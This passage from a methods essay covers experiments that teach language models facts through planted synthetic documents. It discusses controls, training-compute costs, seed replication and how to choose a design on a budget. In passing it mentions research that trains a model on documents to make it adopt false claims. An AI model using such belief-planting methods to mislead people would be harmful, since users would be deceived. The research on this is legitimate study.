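The amounts of text needed in these experiments don't carry over to frontier models. Slocum and colleagues found that a model usually adopted a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, but the claim contradicted what the model had already learned, and the model trained on little else. A frontier model might need far less text to learn a fact that contradicts nothing, or more if the fact makes up a tiny share of the training mixture. These experiments also don't test the claim that extraction is nearly impossible without augmentation. Repeating the original documents raised accuracy in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but the model had probably already seen the Wikipedia facts in other wordings.

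### Better controls

The simplest control is to give the original model the same test. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the original Llama already agreed with many of the false claims about recent events. The researchers had chosen surprising events, so denials of them sounded plausible. Without the original model's score, some of this agreement would have looked like an effect of the planted documents.

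A model that scores higher than the untouched model after training on planted documents may have learned the facts, or it may only have picked up the documents' style or become more willing to accept claims. To test this, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same documents with the answers swapped among subjects, so that Anya is given another person's birth city. The second copy would see the same names, cities and style equally often. If it did as well on the original facts as the first copy, the first copy's score couldn't come from having learned who was born where. This works best for short, independent facts, because swapping the answers in a story would make it incoherent.

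Web text needs its own control because it can limit forgetting and also affect how well the model learns the new facts. Researchers could train another copy of the model on web text alone, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did.

Timing is harder to control. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on several groups of people, one after another. It learned each new group more easily than the one before until the falling learning rate slowed it down, and it usually forgot the earlier groups. But when the learning rate was very low at the end, it sometimes remembered the second-to-last group better than the last. So whether a model remembers late facts better depends on the learning rate as well as on the time left to forget them.

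To test this in a larger model, researchers could plant the same documents in saved versions from early and late in one pretraining run, continue each version to the end of the run with the original data and learning rates, and then test it. The early version would probably have forgotten many of the planted facts by then, so researchers should compare extraction only on the facts that each model still has memorized.

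## What each kind of experiment costs

Every added control means another training run, so the price of a run largely decides how carefully researchers can test a result. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a small part of the work when the texts are short. For a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

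The smallest biography model, for example, had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.9 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Allen-Zhu reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 hours on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-center chips, and costs roughly $100,000. That is about $2 per 10¹⁸ operations. The table uses the rule and this price to estimate the cost of the main designs, excluding the cost of generating synthetic text.

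| Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only, smallest model | 124 million | 3.9 billion | 3 × 10¹⁸ | $6 |
| Biographies only, largest model | 682 million | 9.8 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
| Biographies mixed with web text | 70 million | 32 billion | 1 × 10¹⁹ | $30 |
| Continued pretraining, one pass through the EntiGraph text | 8 billion | 455 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $45 |
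| Ten experiments in one web-text run | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
| Hubble, shorter run | 8 billion | 100 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | $10,000 |
| Architecture comparison, one run | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 5 × 10²² | $100,000 |
| Continued pretraining on all of Wikipedia | 8 billion | 8 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | $800,000 |

The smallest figures are probably too low, because large chips tend to run small models inefficiently. Allen-Zhu estimates that a run on his artificial tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of his large runs. The large runs averaged at least 15,000 chip-hours, so an artificial-task run would cost very roughly $40 to $400.

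Adding web text can be inexpensive. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on biographies and web text for less than the cost of the largest model trained on biographies alone. Continued pretraining looks cheap because someone else has already paid for most of the training. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on its 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.5 million at the same price.

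### The distance to the frontier

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is about 2,000 times the compute used in the trillion-token run and more than 30 million times that used in the smallest biography run. The count includes the training stages after pretraining, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

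However, the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of how much two models differ. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models matched Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks after a fifteenth as much training. Training after pretraining can also change a model a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. An experiment could therefore come close to a frontier model's pretraining and still miss changes made by later training.

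Developers could easily afford the realistic designs. Allen-Zhu's 64 large runs took more than a million chip-hours, or at least $2.5 million at his price. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A university group could not afford the same 64 runs.

### What cheap runs make possible

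Allen-Zhu and Li prepared a basic version of the template biographies and 15 versions augmented in different ways. Training a 124-million-parameter model on each of the 16 versions, once with questions mixed in and once without, takes 32 runs and about 10²⁰ operations. That costs about $200, compared with $3.2 million for 32 trillion-token runs.

The fine-tuning tests may have taken more computation than the pretraining. If every sequence was full, one fine-tuning run covered 1.2 billion tokens, nearly a third as many as pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li tried 31 settings on their basic model, so finding one that worked would have taken several times as much computation as pretraining the model. Their claim was broad enough to justify the search.

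Cheap runs also let researchers repeat an experiment with different random seeds, which change the initial parameters or the order of the data. If a score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of

SE = σ · √(2 / n)

Suppose the standard deviation between runs of the same condition, σ, is one percentage point. With one run per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is 1.4 points, so a one-point difference is very weak evidence of a real effect. Researchers need eight runs per condition for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. Those 16 runs would cost about $100 with the smallest biography model and $1.6 million with the trillion-token design.

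The main biography result doesn't need repeat runs, because variation between seeds couldn't plausibly produce a jump from 9.7% to 96.6%. Shuffling the sentences once lowered accuracy instead of raising it, but by only about 5 points, so it would be sensible to check that result with a few more runs at $6 each.

Realistic experiments usually look for smaller effects, such as the 0.9 points that Nvidia gained by replacing repeated pages with rewritten ones. Smaller effects take more runs to detect, and each realistic run is also more expensive.

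### When researchers can afford only one or two runs

Allen-Zhu trained each large model at two or three learning rates instead of repeating it with different seeds. This shows whether a conclusion survives a second run, and also guards against favoring a design only because it had a better learning rate. Unequal tuning can be a greater danger than variation between runs. He cites Wen and colleagues, who examined new optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters. Earlier work had claimed that these saved 29 to 50% of training, but Wen and colleagues found a saving of at most 9% over well-tuned baselines in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

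Reporting the best of several runs favors models that get more runs. At the two smaller sizes, the linear models were trained with three learning rates and the transformers with two, and Allen-Zhu's summary uses the best score on each task. If the rates were equally good and chance moved each score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three would beat the best of two by about 0.3 points on average. At 3 billion parameters, the best linear models led the best transformer by only 0.4 points on the 13 benchmarks. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that the setup favors the linear models. This makes their weakness at retrieval more convincing and their lead on benchmarks less convincing.

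Scores also fluctuate within a run. MMLU accuracy moved by 2 to 3 points between saved versions of the same model, so a difference at the end of training may depend on when training stopped. Comparing whole training curves, as Allen-Zhu did, reduces this noise and requires only some extra testing, but it can't show how the results would differ with another seed.

Wei and colleagues learned more from their Hubble runs by randomizing how often each text appeared. With insertions in about 818,000 training sequences, they could precisely estimate the effect of repetition in each model. But the replication is only across texts, so if a random seed made one model forget more than usual, the results for all the texts in that model would be affected together.

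Their eight main models cover every combination of size, amount of training text, and presence or absence of insertions, so each model can be used to study all three factors. By the rule above, the eight cost about $135,000. Wei and colleagues tested timing and interference only in models with 1 billion parameters, and those nine runs together cost about as much as one short run with 8 billion. But at the smaller size, the model trained on paraphrased biographies could not produce any of the facts from memory, which limits what the timing results can show.

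### Dividing one run among ten experiments

Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one training run that would cost about $4,000, or about $400 per experiment. They didn't have to pay for a baseline run because OLMo's developers had already trained and published the baseline model.

Testing for interference would add about 1.1%, or $45, to the cost of the full run, assuming 100 steps at the same batch size for each of the ten experiments and a control.

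Researchers could spend the savings on replication. Three shared runs with different seeds would repeat all ten experiments three times for $12,000, or $24,000 if each run needed its own baseline. Even $24,000 is much less than it would cost to run each experiment once by itself. Without such repeats, all ten results depend on one seed, so an effect could be peculiar to that model even if the results agree with earlier work.

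Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the general finding of each, though not always the size of the effect. For example, leaking test questions 144 times raised the model's score on them by 19 percentage points, less than in the original study. Sharing a training run among experiments therefore seems safe for finding the direction of an effect, but its measured size may depend on the particular model and length of training.

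A single training run can include only a limited number of experiments. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became noticeably worse when more than 3% of the training data was repeated text. The ten experiments altered 1.8% of the data. Adding an experiment like Gu and colleagues', where biographies make up 20 to 45% of the text, or changing the architecture would change the conditions for every other experiment in the run.

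### The cost of generating the text

A program can fill in biography templates for almost nothing, but documents written by a language model take computation. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it. When Yang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 334 million tokens for the EntiGraph experiment, the writing alone took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or $11 at the training price. The true cost was probably higher, because models write one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than training does.

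When a model generates text from source documents, reading them can take more compute than writing the new text. The source documents averaged about 4,900 tokens. If the model wrote 500 tokens per request and reread the whole document each time, reading took about ten times as many operations as writing, and over three times as many as one training pass through the finished text. Storing and reusing the model's intermediate results for each document would avoid most of the repeated reading.

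Generating a very large dataset can take as much compute as a large training run. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter rewriter needed about 5 × 10²² operations to write 1.9 trillion tokens, roughly as many as it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Nvidia published the rewritten text, so Allen-Zhu could train on it without repeating that computation.

### Choosing a design for a budget

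For researchers with a few hundred dollars, training from scratch on invented text is the best way to find out whether an effect is possible and what causes it. They can repeat each condition, probe the models and vary one detail at a time. Spending the same money on a single larger model would be more realistic but leave too little for controls.

About $1,000 is enough to compare kinds of training text by continued pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model. At $45 per pass through a text the size of EntiGraph's, researchers could train five copies of the model on varied documents, five on repeated originals and five on documents with the answers swapped. This design can test which kind of text helps more, such as new sentence orders or new wordings, but it is less suited to studying how a model retains facts through a long pretraining run.

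To measure how a threshold changes with model size, researchers need several sizes more than one large model. Training models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens each would cost about $650 in total. Training all four at each of six mixing ratios would cost about $4,000, the same as one shared run with 1.5 billion parameters. The shared run is better for studying repetition, timing or forgetting in ordinary web text, where planted facts are rare.

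With $100,000, a group could train one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens or ten on 100 billion each. The ten shorter runs look more useful for studying extractability, because the group could train several seeds with each fact in one wording and several with varied wordings, at a model size where paraphrasing has already made a difference. The single long run makes sense for testing whether a model retains facts diluted in much more text, or for studying a skill that appears only after long training.

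Claims about fine-tuning are cheaper to test because researchers can use models that others have already trained. One fine-tuning run as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's would cost about $125 on an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, and running all 31 settings would cost less than $4,000. The original extraction test on a web-trained model with known exposures may cost only a few hundred dollars, because a much shorter run would probably be enough for a model that can already interpret questions.
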